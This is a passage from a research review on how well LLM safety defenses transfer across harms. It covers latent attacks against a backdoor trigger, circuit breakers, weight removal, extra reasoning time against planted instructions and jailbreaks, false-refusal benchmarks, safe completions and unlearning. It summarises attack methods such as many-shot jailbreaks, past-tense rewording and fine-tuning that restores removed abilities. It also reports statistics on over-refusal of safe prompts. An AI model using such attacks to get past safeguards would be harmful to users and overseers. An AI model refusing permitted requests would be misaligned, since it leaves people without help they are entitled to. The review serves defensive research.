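The backdoor experiment covered five models. A separate model scored their replies, giving safer ones higher scores. For one of the five, replies to prompts containing the trigger scored −12.9 before preference training and −8.7 after it. Adding latent attacks raised the score to 2.7 and also helped on the other four models.

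Unlearning is the most clearly defined of the three targets. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model on biology papers to forget hazardous knowledge, then tested it on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 62.5%. A simple unlearning method reduced this to 37.4%, and adding latent attacks reduced it to 26.9%. But much of the knowledge was still recoverable. After repeated retraining on two hazardous examples, models unlearned with latent attacks regained an average of 59.9% of the lost performance, compared with 74.7% for those unlearned without them.

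One technique improved results on both a clearly defined knowledge test and a broad collection of harmful requests. This is encouraging for developers who want to adapt it, but none of the experiments used training examples with disputed labels.

Circuit breakers gave similar results. Zou and colleagues used them to train an image-reading model on a mixture of harms, then attacked it with altered images. Compliance fell from 86.4% to zero for hateful or biased requests and from 96.3% to 18.5% for fraud. The ranking means little because the test had only 133 prompts across seven categories, but hate was clearly no harder to block than fraud once the team had left out the borderline prompts.

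Kasliwal and colleagues made separate edits for crime, hate, sexual content, and requests for medical or legal advice, and tested each edit on its own category. They treat medical and legal advice as gray areas, and when tuning those edits they accepted a false refusal rate of up to 15%, compared with 10% for the other categories.

Even with that allowance, the edits enforced the gray-area rules less well. On Llama 3.1 8B, the edited models refused 83.6% of the forbidden crime requests, 51.4% of the medical ones and 42.6% of the legal ones. Across the six models tested, refusal ranged from 67.0% to 90.8% for crime, but only from 14.2% to 66.4% for medical advice and from 26.0% to 65.0% for legal advice. These are refusal rates after editing, not gains, and the models' starting points varied widely. Still, a developer who trained such a model on exactly these harms would have a defense that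 lets through about half of the forbidden medical and legal requests, even with no attacker involved.

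## Evidence from inside the models

A defense against one kind of harm may also protect against another because models use some of the same internal parts to produce both. The clusters of harmful replies that Zhang and colleagues plotted fit this explanation, but a plot can't show which parts of a model produced the replies. A stronger test is to remove some of the model's weights and see which abilities disappear.

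*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* looks for weights that help a model write harmful replies but matter little for ordinary tasks, sets them to zero, and measures what changes. Orgad (2026), who led the project, said in a talk that the method isn't unlearning and that she doesn't "sell" it as a defense against jailbreaks, though a defense might start from it. The results are therefore more useful for explaining transfer from narrow targets to broad policies than for judging any particular defense.

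### How the researchers chose the weights

The team disabled each model's refusals and had it answer 412 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. They then gave every weight W a score, averaged over the replies:

score = W × ∂L/∂W, where L = −log P(harmful reply | request).

The derivative ∂L/∂W is the rate at which L changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes L by roughly the negative of the score. If W is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing the weight would raise L by about 0.1 and make the harmful reply about 10% less likely. A single weight in a real model would have a much smaller effect. The weights with the most negative scores contribute most to harmful replies. The team left weights with positive scores alone because those make harmful replies less likely.

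To protect ordinary abilities, the team scored the weights again on 412 harmless instructions and answers. This time they ignored each score's sign, since a weight with a large effect in either direction could be important. They removed only the weights that ranked high for harmful replies but not for harmless ones.

The team chose the cutoffs by searching for settings that made harmful replies rare on separate AdvBench requests while preserving accuracy on trivia questions. They removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

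### What disappeared with them

The team tested Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful requests. They graded the replies from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT's classifier. In the hardest test, they disabled the model's refusals and prefilled the start of a harmful reply. Removing the weights cut Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. After the removal, the smaller Qwen model scored 0.13 and the larger one 0.46, so two of the three models kept much of their harmful ability.

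The models often produced repetitive nonsense instead of a harmful answer, much as models with circuit breakers do. More frequent refusals therefore explain only part of the drop in harmful replies.

Results varied between attacks. The score for a jailbreak that combines translated requests with role-play instructions fell by more than 99% on all three models. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented examples of a chatbot complying, still worked fairly well on Llama. Its score fell only from 0.43 to 0.24 with 256 examples, and didn't fall at all with 16.

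Two comparisons suggest that the team found weights specific to harmful replies. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. When the team used the same method to remove factual knowledge, the ability to write harmful replies declined roughly in step with trivia accuracy, so the method doesn't cleanly separate every ability from the rest.

The weights behind harmful replies are spread across many layers, however. To disable refusals, the team needed to remove refusal weights from only five to seven consecutive layers, but they found no such short stretch for harmful replies. In Llama, matching the full effect took a run of 16 of the 32 layers, and in the Qwen models no run covering half of the layers was enough.

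### From one kind of harm to another

The team then chose which weights to remove using one category of harm and tested the model on another, leaving out requests that belonged to both. Removing the weights that supported malware also made the models much worse at producing hate speech, instructions for physical harm, and adult content. Almost every pair of categories gave a similar result.

Malware and physical harm also shared many of their highest-ranked weights, while harmful replies and trivia answers shared almost none. Together, these results are good evidence that different harms depend partly on the same weights, but they don't show that representation rerouting or Safe Unlearning acts on those weights.

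The experiment also doesn't show that these weights are enough to produce a harmful reply. A model stripped of all its other weights stops working. Producing malware and producing hate speech may require one shared component as well as others that differ. A defense should transfer between the two if it disrupts the shared component, but not if it disrupts one that only malware requires.

The team chose malware, physical harm, hate speech, adult content and privacy violations as genuinely harmful test categories. Most of the requests were overt. The experiment provides little evidence about cases like a biased loan decision or a dating script that only some developers would forbid.

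Even some clearly harmful behavior seems to depend on weights other than the harmful-reply weights. Training a model on bad advice about one subject, such as reckless investing, can lead it to give harmful answers to innocent questions about unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Removing the harmful-reply weights before such training reduced the problem only occasionally. Removing weights the team identified using the bad advice itself worked much better.

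### The role of safety training

The shared machinery may come partly from safety training. The researchers compared pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had been trained further. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness they could achieve without losing more than five percentage points of trivia accuracy. All of these tests used prefilling.

| Model | Pretrained | After further training | After further training, with refusals disabled |
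|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.5% | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.4% | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.3% | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 37.1% | 99.1% | 72.8% |

Llama fits the explanation well, and so does Mistral, whose further training did not explicitly cover safety. Once the team disabled Mistral's refusals, they could barely reduce its harmful replies without damaging its other abilities. The Qwen models show almost no gap, but their pretrained versions already refused or gave warnings on at least 40% of the requests. The researchers suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included examples of refusals.

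OLMo's developers publish versions from each stage of training, so researchers can see when the change happens. With refusals disabled, the reduction was 38.5% after the first round of fine-tuning on example answers and 83.1% after preference training. The researchers note that only a controlled experiment could separate the effect of safety training from that of more training in general.

These figures measure how easily harmful replies separate from ordinary abilities, not how much different harms have in common. If safety training creates the shared machinery, it may mainly link the harms that models learn to refuse. Defenses would then transfer well among those harms and poorly to requests the models never learned to refuse, such as sorting people's profiles by nationality. That would fit the failures Zhang and colleagues found on AIR-Bench, although nobody has tested this explanation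 directly.

### The effect on harmless questions

Removing the weights had little effect on most standard tests of ability. The largest drop was in following instructions. The team suspected that such tests would miss damage to harmless subjects close to harmful ones, so they generated harmless questions about financial advice, a subject where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those for insider trading strategies.

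Llama's refusal rate on the harmless questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the smaller one apologized in 73.0% of its replies and the larger one in 45.9%, up from zero for both. A fraud policy requires a model to tell legitimate financial requests from criminal ones, and here the intervention changed how the models responded to both.

The models could still recognize harmful requests but became worse at telling them apart from harmless ones. When asked whether a request was harmful, Llama still flagged virtually all of the harmful ones, but it also flagged 32% of the harmless ones, up from 2%. The smaller Qwen model refused to answer this question 91% of the time unless the researchers supplied the first words of its response.

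### Recovery after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples restored much of the models' ability to write harmful replies. The knowledge had evidently stayed in the models, and anyone able to retrain an open-weight model could recover at least some of that ability.

The recovered replies were often less useful than they looked. The researchers had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how much each reply would help a malicious user. Replies from fine-tuned models that still had all their weights had a median rating of 9, while more of the replies from models without the harmful-reply weights were rated between 1 and 4. Scores from StrongREJECT's classifier did not always reflect this difference. When asked for a poem presenting a genocide positively, one model without those weights wrote a poem condemning it. The classifier gave that poem a harmfulness score of 0.47, higher than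 the 0.36 it gave the intact model's poem of praise.

### Training a model toward one kind of harm

If different harms rely on the same internal mechanisms, training a model to comply with one kind of harmful request should make it comply with others. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, tested this on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by using reinforcement learning to reward harmful replies to requests from a single AIR-Bench category. The resulting models averaged about 4.6 for harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, across all the categories tested, and were only slightly more harmful in the category they had trained on. The main exception was the model trained on privacy violations, whose harmful behavior spread less.

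This result may have more to do with refusal than with how models write harmful replies. Kabir and Tiganj trained models in the same way on a mixture of harms, and when asked, the models still judged harmful requests to be policy violations. Telling them to reflect on safety before answering cut Qwen's harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 and Llama's from 5.0 to 2.7. The training seems to have changed the models' general tendency to comply without erasing their ability to recognize harm. A defense that strengthens refusal might transfer to other harms for the same reason, but many jailbreaks work by getting around refusal.

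### How models can share machinery and still tell harms apart

A model's activations can also contain separate information about different kinds of harmful behavior. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that some models write before answering. They collected 1,018 reasoning traces in which models moved toward harmful answers, and labeled each of the 56,931 sentences with one of 16 behaviors, such as talking oneself out of refusing, breaking a harmful task into steps, or suggesting ways to avoid detection. They report that the behaviors are separable in the models' activations, but that detectors using those activations became much less accurate as the labels became more specific.

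These labels describe what a sentence does in the reasoning, not which harm the answer would cause. For example, traces about malware and harassment can both include a sentence that breaks the task into steps. The separation Kakkar and colleagues report is therefore not evidence that models produce malware and harassment by different mechanisms.

Different categories of harm could share a mechanism even if a detector could read the category directly from a model's activations. A model has to represent what a request is about to answer it, so its activations will contain some information about the category. For example, a model could represent each request with three numbers. The first is high for anything harmful, the second for anything about computers, and the third for anything about social groups.

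| Request | Representation | With the first number blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | (4, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Hate speech | (4, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Harmless programming question | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |

If later layers depend on the first number to write either kind of harmful reply, blocking it stops both without affecting the reply to the programming question. Malware and hate speech remain just as easy to tell apart, because the second and third numbers are enough to distinguish them.

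Suppose a model represents harmfulness with one number and programming with another. A defense trained only on malware could work by suppressing either one. Suppressing the harmfulness number would also protect against hate speech, while suppressing the programming number would only block programming answers, including harmless ones. Training the model to keep answering harmless programming questions would therefore favor suppressing harmfulness. In this simplified picture, whether a defense works for other harms depends partly on the harmless examples in its training data.

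## Experiments with clear and ambiguous rules

Researchers can test whether a defense needs a clear rule by keeping the defense the same and changing the rule. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Their defense was extra reasoning time, which lets a model write out more intermediate steps before it answers. They tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against any of the attacks.

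### Clear rules

In the arithmetic tests, the prompt contained an instruction to ignore everything inside a marked span, where the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven. In a browsing test, a web page contained planted instructions to output a fixed word. A third test used a set of unambiguous internal OpenAI rules about how the company's models should behave.

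Attack success usually fell toward zero as reasoning time increased. This held for many-shot attacks, for an adaptive attacker that could revise its prompt up to 25 times, and to a large extent for a white-box attacker that optimized the model's input vectors directly. However, a little reasoning sometimes helped the attacker, apparently because the model could not follow the attacker's instructions without it. The team also found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack.

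### Misuse requests

Results were different when the adaptive attacker started from StrongREJECT's forbidden questions and could rewrite them freely. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the grader and the policy. The grader compared each reply with the original question, but the model had seen only the rewritten one. In one case, the original question was how to hide a suicide plan from crisis services, and the attacker rewrote it as a neutral request to compare online privacy tools. A useful answer to the new question is relevant to the old one, but it may not violate any policy.

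A similar problem arose when the team rephrased the questions in the past tense. Many-shot attacks then succeeded up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original wording, and more reasoning didn't seem to help. The grader marked one reply as harmful because it described how people had plagiarized academic work in the past, though the researchers saw nothing illegal in the reply.

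Whether that reply is a failure depends on the policy. If the policy permits a general account of plagiarism, the model obeyed it and the grader was wrong. If the policy permits the account but it would help a student cheat, the policy's definition of harm has a gap. If the policy forbids the account, the model failed to follow it, and we would expect more reasoning to help only in this case. The researchers reached their explanation by reading samples, so the attacker's success rate may include all three cases. Someone could separate them by grading each reply against the written policy while also looking at the rewritten question.

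Zaremba and colleagues compare the policy to a law and the model to a judge. More time to think can make the judge more reliable, but it doesn't close loopholes in the law.

### Evidence that reasoning helps with broad policies

Reasoning did help with misuse requests when the jailbreaks were fixed in advance. The team combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 questions that violated OpenAI's policies, then scored the worst 10% of replies to each question. Scores improved almost steadily as reasoning time increased. Most fixed jailbreaks disguise a request without changing what it asks for, so a useful answer would still violate the policies.

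Forty human testers also found o1-preview harder to jailbreak when it reasoned longer. They tried to make it violate its policies on erotic content, illicit behavior, extremism and self-harm, without knowing how much reasoning time it had. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning-time settings, then tried each prompt at the other four.

| Reasoning setting | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
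|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other settings | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Expert judges assessed these attacks against OpenAI's policies, so a mismatched grader is less of a concern. The averages are imprecise because each setting had only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given setting had the same independent chance of success, the difference between 11.0 and 22.6 would be about twice its standard error, and chance could easily explain the differences among the middle settings. The success rate per attempt fell from about 9% to 4%, which is probably a real improvement on broad policies but still well above the near-zero rates on arithmetic.

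The arithmetic and misuse tests differ in more than the clarity of their rules. The arithmetic prompt stated the rule and let the attacker write only part of the text. In the misuse test, the attacker wrote the whole request and the model had to rely on policies learned in training. The test with OpenAI's unambiguous rules is a fairer comparison with the misuse test, because the attacker had the same freedom in both. More reasoning still helped in the test with unambiguous rules.

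Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar split in 12 open-weight models. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to about 75%, and from protecting a secret in about 60% of cases to about 80%. Refusal rates barely changed on SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 categories of harmful requests.

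Wu and colleagues suggest that the result may be due to the ambiguity of harmful requests. No attacker had rewritten these requests, so the mismatch at OpenAI can't explain it. But their prompts for the other two tasks told the model what to protect, and they credit those instructions for much of the gain, so explicit instructions may have mattered as much as clear rules.

The models' training may also be part of the problem. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that reasoning in open safety-trained models often acts as a "rubber stamp" for the final decision instead of resolving ambiguity. It proposes reinforcement learning with competing rewards for different segments of the model's output. If this kind of training works well, reasoning might help with ambiguous requests after all.

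### The resemblance hypothesis

Unclear rules can't be the only obstacle, because reasoning also did little against some attacks on image classification, where each picture has a correct label. On 200 photographs altered to fool AI models, a version of o1 that reads images still failed 39% of the time at its highest reasoning level, down from 46%.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, propose that extra computation helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model that can't interpret an altered picture can't reason reliably about it. One model that wasn't trained on such pictures described an altered photograph of a water bird as a person swimming.

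They tested this on three related models with different amounts of training on attacked images. A white-box attacker altered images until the model misreported a feature such as an object's shape. The defense was a written instruction to trust an accurate description in the prompt if it conflicted with the image. The researchers added computation by repeating the description, not by having the model reason. The table shows the average number of optimization steps the attacker needed over 12 tests.

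| Model | Training on attacked images | Without the instruction | With the description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

When the attacker could change each pixel only a quarter as much, the lightly trained model benefited more, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2. This fits the hypothesis, because smaller changes leave the picture closer to what the model saw in training.

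The team also had the models reason step by step about the 200 altered photographs. Accuracy rose from 38% to 44.5% for the model with no such training, from 56% to 65.5% with light training, and from 62% to 73% with extensive training. Only the last two gains passed the team's significance test. With only 200 images, gains of 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points are too close together to show much of a trend. A test on a larger reasoning model is more persuasive, because longer reasoning helped that model substantially only after the team had retrained its image-reading component on attacked images.

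The hypothesis doesn't explain OpenAI's result on rewritten misuse requests. Those requests were in ordinary English, which is well represented in training data, so extra reasoning should have helped. An unclear policy or a mismatched grader is the more likely explanation.

### False refusals

A defense for a broad policy also has to let permitted requests through. XSTest's 250 safe prompts are now too easy to test this, since Llama 3 70B answers nearly all of them. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrote each into five prompts that sounded alarming but were meant to be harmless. Three other models voted on which prompts were safe. About 80,000 passed, including a hard subset of roughly 1,000 that several leading models refused.

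Cui and colleagues found that, across 32 models, those that rejected more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They also found that many jailbreak defenses significantly raised false refusals when added to a model. A low attack success rate may therefore partly reflect general caution.

The safe labels aren't perfect either. The three-model vote passed 96% of safe prompts and 16% of harmful ones in a comparison with expert labels. If 100 in every 1,000 prompts were harmful before the vote, the share still harmful afterwards would be

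(100 × 0.16) / (900 × 0.96 + 100 × 0.16) ≈ 1.8%.

That is about 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts, although the researchers believe the starting share was lower. Models tend to refuse harmful prompts, so any that remained would be concentrated in the hard subset, and some refusals counted as false there may be correct.

Researchers must also count refusals correctly. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety classifier labels the refusal of a harmless question as safe, because a refusal contains nothing harmful. On fine-tuned Gemma models, such a classifier usually found fewer false refusals than a search for stock refusal phrases did.

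### Why a wider target catches more permitted requests

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed false-refusal tests of circuit breakers. They trained three models to resist multi-turn jailbreaks, which work toward a harmful answer over several messages that may look innocent. Circuit breakers raised Llama 3 8B's false refusals from 6.8% to 23.6% on XSTest and from 8.0% to 36.0% on OR-Bench. Mistral 7B's rose from 10.0% to 45.2% on XSTest and from 4.3% to 55.0% on OR-Bench.

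These increases are much larger than in earlier tests of circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues measured a rise of four points for Llama on ordinary ChatGPT requests, and the ripple-effect study found a rise of about one point on XSTest, but the tests used different prompts and training data. An experiment on Qwen2.5 7B shows how much the training data can matter. The ActorAttack column shows results for one of the multi-turn jailbreaks, and the other four columns show false refusals on sets of safe prompts.

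| Training, with each row adding to the one above | ActorAttack success | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.0% | 6.0% | 19.3% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Circuit breaker with single-turn harmful examples | 63.0% | 9.2% | 19.0% | 6.7% | 14.7% |
| Multi-turn harmful examples | 15.5% | 20.4% | 26.0% | 34.0% | 43.7% |
| Safe look-alike examples | 15.5% | 18.0% | 28.3% | 6.3% | 25.0% |
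| A loss term separating the two | 17.5% | 10.4% | 16.7% | 5.3% | 15.0% |

Adding the multi-turn examples made the defense far more effective, but false refusals rose sharply on OR-Bench and PHTest. The examples widened the target to cover more ways of asking for harmful content, not necessarily more kinds of harm. A policy that covered more kinds of harm could also increase false refusals.

Lu and colleagues attribute the problem to overlap between a model's representations of harmful replies and of harmless replies on similar subjects. Suppose a model represents how alarming a conversation is with a single number. Overt requests for harmful content score from 8 to 10, multi-turn attacks from 5 to 9, and innocent questions about drugs or weapons from 3 to 7. A defense that blocks scores above 7.5 allows the innocent questions but misses many of the multi-turn attacks. Lowering the cutoff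 to 5 catches those attacks but also blocks many of the innocent questions. To avoid this trade-off, the model needs another feature that distinguishes the attacks from the innocent questions.

The added loss term encourages the model to develop such a feature. Training tends to move representations of harmful text toward those of refusals, so the team pushed the refusals away from the safe look-alikes with

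ReLU(cos(*refusal*, *safe look-alike*)).

This loss is zero when the two vectors are at a right angle. Training with it reduced false refusals on all four tests, including XSTest and OKTest, where the look-alike examples had helped little or not at all. Those examples had helped most on OR-Bench, the test they came from. Like the other training methods, this one needs someone to sort the examples.

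A low false-refusal rate can also mean that a defense isn't working. On a reasoning model based on Llama 8B, the circuit breaker raised XSTest refusals only from 0.4% to 1.6%, but it also lowered attack success on HarmBench only from 55.4% to 52.8%.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

Both refusal training and these tests treat a response as either a refusal or an answer. That works badly for dual-use requests, which a model can often answer safely in general terms. OpenAI's refusal-trained o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a fireworks material, but refused when a user asked for the same information in more suspicious wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to fix this in GPT-5.

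OpenAI first changed the test in its policy on illicit behavior from whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the reply would make harmful action materially easier. The new policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not actionable instructions. The model should still refuse anyone who openly plans to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

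The model then learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a limited safe answer, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward for each reply is

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a dual-use question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favors the overview. If the grader instead gave the detailed answer 0.7 for safety, its reward would be 0.7 and training would favor the details. The method can represent degrees of harm, but it still depends on accurate grading of borderline answers.

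Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one using safe completions and the other using refusals. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behavior. Its safe replies were also more helpful. The gap was largest for malicious prompts, at more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of only refusing.

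GPT-5 was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many other ways. The grader rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies about biological risks, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two smaller models on prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the other version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The gains therefore don't depend entirely on OpenAI's definition of safety. But these experiments didn't include an attacker who adapted to the new training.

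### Later tests of safe completion

Safe completion seems to carry over poorly to images. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that read both text and images, and found that the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completions, at an average of only 7.9%. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious. It keeps a model's existing decisions about when to refuse, but steers its refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

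*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, on 115 tasks. Each task came in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version that differed mainly in the user's apparent intent. The researchers also reworded each dual-use prompt four times without changing its meaning. On average, models answered all five wordings safely in 53% of cases and unsafely in 21%. In 25%, they answered some wordings safely and others unsafely.

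The automated grader judged 58% of high-level answers on the risky topic unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task. Models may have answered different kinds of requests in different ways, so the figures don't show that changing the form of an answer would make it safer. There may also be another mismatch between a grader and a policy here, because the benchmark may be stricter than OpenAI's policy, which permits some broad overviews.

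Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts that a model had answered unsafely and asked the same model how it should respond to them. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had originally given unsafe details. Those failures were clearly not just disagreements about the rule, because the original answers broke limits that the model chose when asked.

Models did not always do worst on the vaguest harms. They were most likely to be safe on all three versions of a task when it involved hate and harassment or physical harm and weapons, and least likely when it involved hazardous substances or privacy. If vagueness were the main obstacle, they should have done worse on hate than on hazardous substances. However, the grader was least reliable on dual-use requests. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, its scores differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points for those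 requests, compared with about 0.2 for benign and malicious ones.

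## Unlearning dangerous knowledge

If a model lacks the knowledge to answer a dual-use question, deciding whether it should answer matters less. Several research teams have therefore tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models or keep models from learning it. They usually test their methods on WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark, or on harmless subjects that stand in for hazardous ones.

### What RMU achieved on WMDP

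Li and colleagues wrote the questions in the WMDP benchmark by mapping the stages of an attack and asking what an attacker would need to know at each stage. The biosecurity questions cover topics such as past bioweapons, research on making pathogens more transmissible, and methods for reconstructing viruses. Most of the cybersecurity questions are about finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The chemistry questions range from obtaining ingredients to deploying a weapon. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,273 questions on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

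The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning with RMU, which scrambles a model's representations of hazardous text. Guessing would score 25% on WMDP. The Zephyr and Yi figures come from Li and colleagues' earlier version of the method. The others come from Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, who unlearned one subject at a time. For those models, the last column shows the version that unlearned biosecurity.

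| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi 34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 83.2% → 44.1% | 57.6% → 27.5% | 82.4% → 82.4% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% → 37.4% | 58.9% → 35.7% | 85.0% → 84.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78.9% → 29.2% | 50.8% → 26.8% | 74.3% → 70.0% |

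RMU lowered Qwen3.5's biosecurity accuracy from 83.2% to 44.1%, removing 67% of its accuracy above the 25% expected by chance. On the other four models, it removed between 79% and 92% of above-chance accuracy. General knowledge scores fell by at most 4.3 points.

Li and colleagues found that Zephyr still did well on college biology and college computer science, but did much worse on virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to what it had unlearned. These steep drops barely change the average MMLU score because the test covers 57 subjects.

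### From multiple-choice questions to open answers

A model can do well on WMDP without knowing much about weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biosecurity questions. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 72.4% on the full set. Its score fell to 64.6% when they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and to 46.3% on another stricter test, where it had to rate each answer separately without seeing the alternatives. Some of the fall in WMDP scores after unlearning could therefore reflect the loss of test-taking shortcuts.

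A model can also score low on a test and still have the knowledge. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested unlearning on harmless facts, such as which city is a country's capital. In the eight RMU runs that edited the deepest layer, the models' accuracy at ranking possible completions fell to between 47% and 60%. But when the researchers asked the models whether each completion was correct and ranked the completions by the probability of "yes", the right one came first every time. These edits also damaged the models' other abilities beyond the limit the researchers had set.

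*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 3,000 open-ended requests for help with misusing science, 500 in each of six subjects. The requests are based on hazards that governments and international bodies regulate. The researchers gave them to two models before and after RMU and had GPT-5 judge the replies. The table shows how often each model violated the policy.

| Subject | Zephyr 7B | Zephyr after RMU | Mixtral 8x7B | Mixtral after RMU |
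|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 93.0% | 87.0% | 79.2% | 57.2% |
| Chemistry | 75.0% | 77.8% | 67.0% | 65.8% |
| Medicine | 91.0% | 90.6% | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Pharmacology | 98.0% | 97.8% | 96.0% | 97.4% |
| Physics | 91.4% | 92.2% | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Psychology | 93.6% | 92.4% | 79.6% | 80.8% |

In biology, Mixtral's violations fell by 22 points, but Zephyr's fell by only six, even though unlearning had brought Zephyr close to chance on WMDP. The judge counted any direct attempt to comply as a violation, even if the answer was only partly correct, so a model that had lost the relevant facts and made up others could still have failed. The result shows that unlearning didn't teach Zephyr to refuse, but not how much dangerous biology it still knew.

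### From the tested questions to the whole subject

Unlearning seems to extend beyond the questions in WMDP. While building the benchmark, Li and colleagues removed 122 biosecurity questions because they contained sensitive information, and kept them as a private test. Zephyr and Yi scored about the same on the private and public questions before unlearning, and their scores on both fell to about the same level afterwards. Neither set was in the training data, so the models hadn't simply been trained to fail those questions.

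This is transfer between similar sets, since the same experts wrote both for the same purpose. The losses in virology show that unlearning also weakens knowledge that a developer would want to keep.

### From one subject to unrelated harms

On SoSBench, unlearning shows almost no benefit outside biology. None of the ten changes in the other subjects is larger than three points, and with 500 requests per subject, chance could explain changes of that size. The chemistry results are hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues describe their models as having unlearned chemistry too, but Li and colleagues applied their method only to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

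Tests like this appear to be rare, especially tests of how models that have unlearned hazardous knowledge handle fraud, hate speech or self-harm. These topics are further from biology than anything in SoSBench.

### Two meanings of unlearning

In the ripple-effect study, RMU's formula protected a Llama model against most attacks seeking kinds of harm left out of its training, but that model was trained on harmful replies instead of scientific papers. Researchers call both procedures unlearning, although training on papers is meant to remove facts, while training on harmful replies is meant to suppress a kind of response.

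Removing facts and suppressing harmful replies also have different tests of success. Removal succeeds if the model can no longer answer questions about the facts, however someone asks, while suppression succeeds if the model stops producing harmful replies, even if it retains the information. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses the second test. It has GPT-4 judge replies to harmful prompts, and counts a reply that contains sensitive words as harmful even if it doesn't answer the prompt.

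Zhang and colleagues give an example of suppression. After Safe Unlearning, the probability of the word "criminal" at one point in a held-out harmful reply fell from 0.51 to about 0.00004. The model presumably retained the concept of a criminal but became much less likely to write the word in that context.

Suppression can cover harms that have no technical literature, but it leaves the underlying abilities in the model, and a new jailbreak might elicit them. Removal avoids this problem only if it actually erases the knowledge.

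### Removed or only hidden

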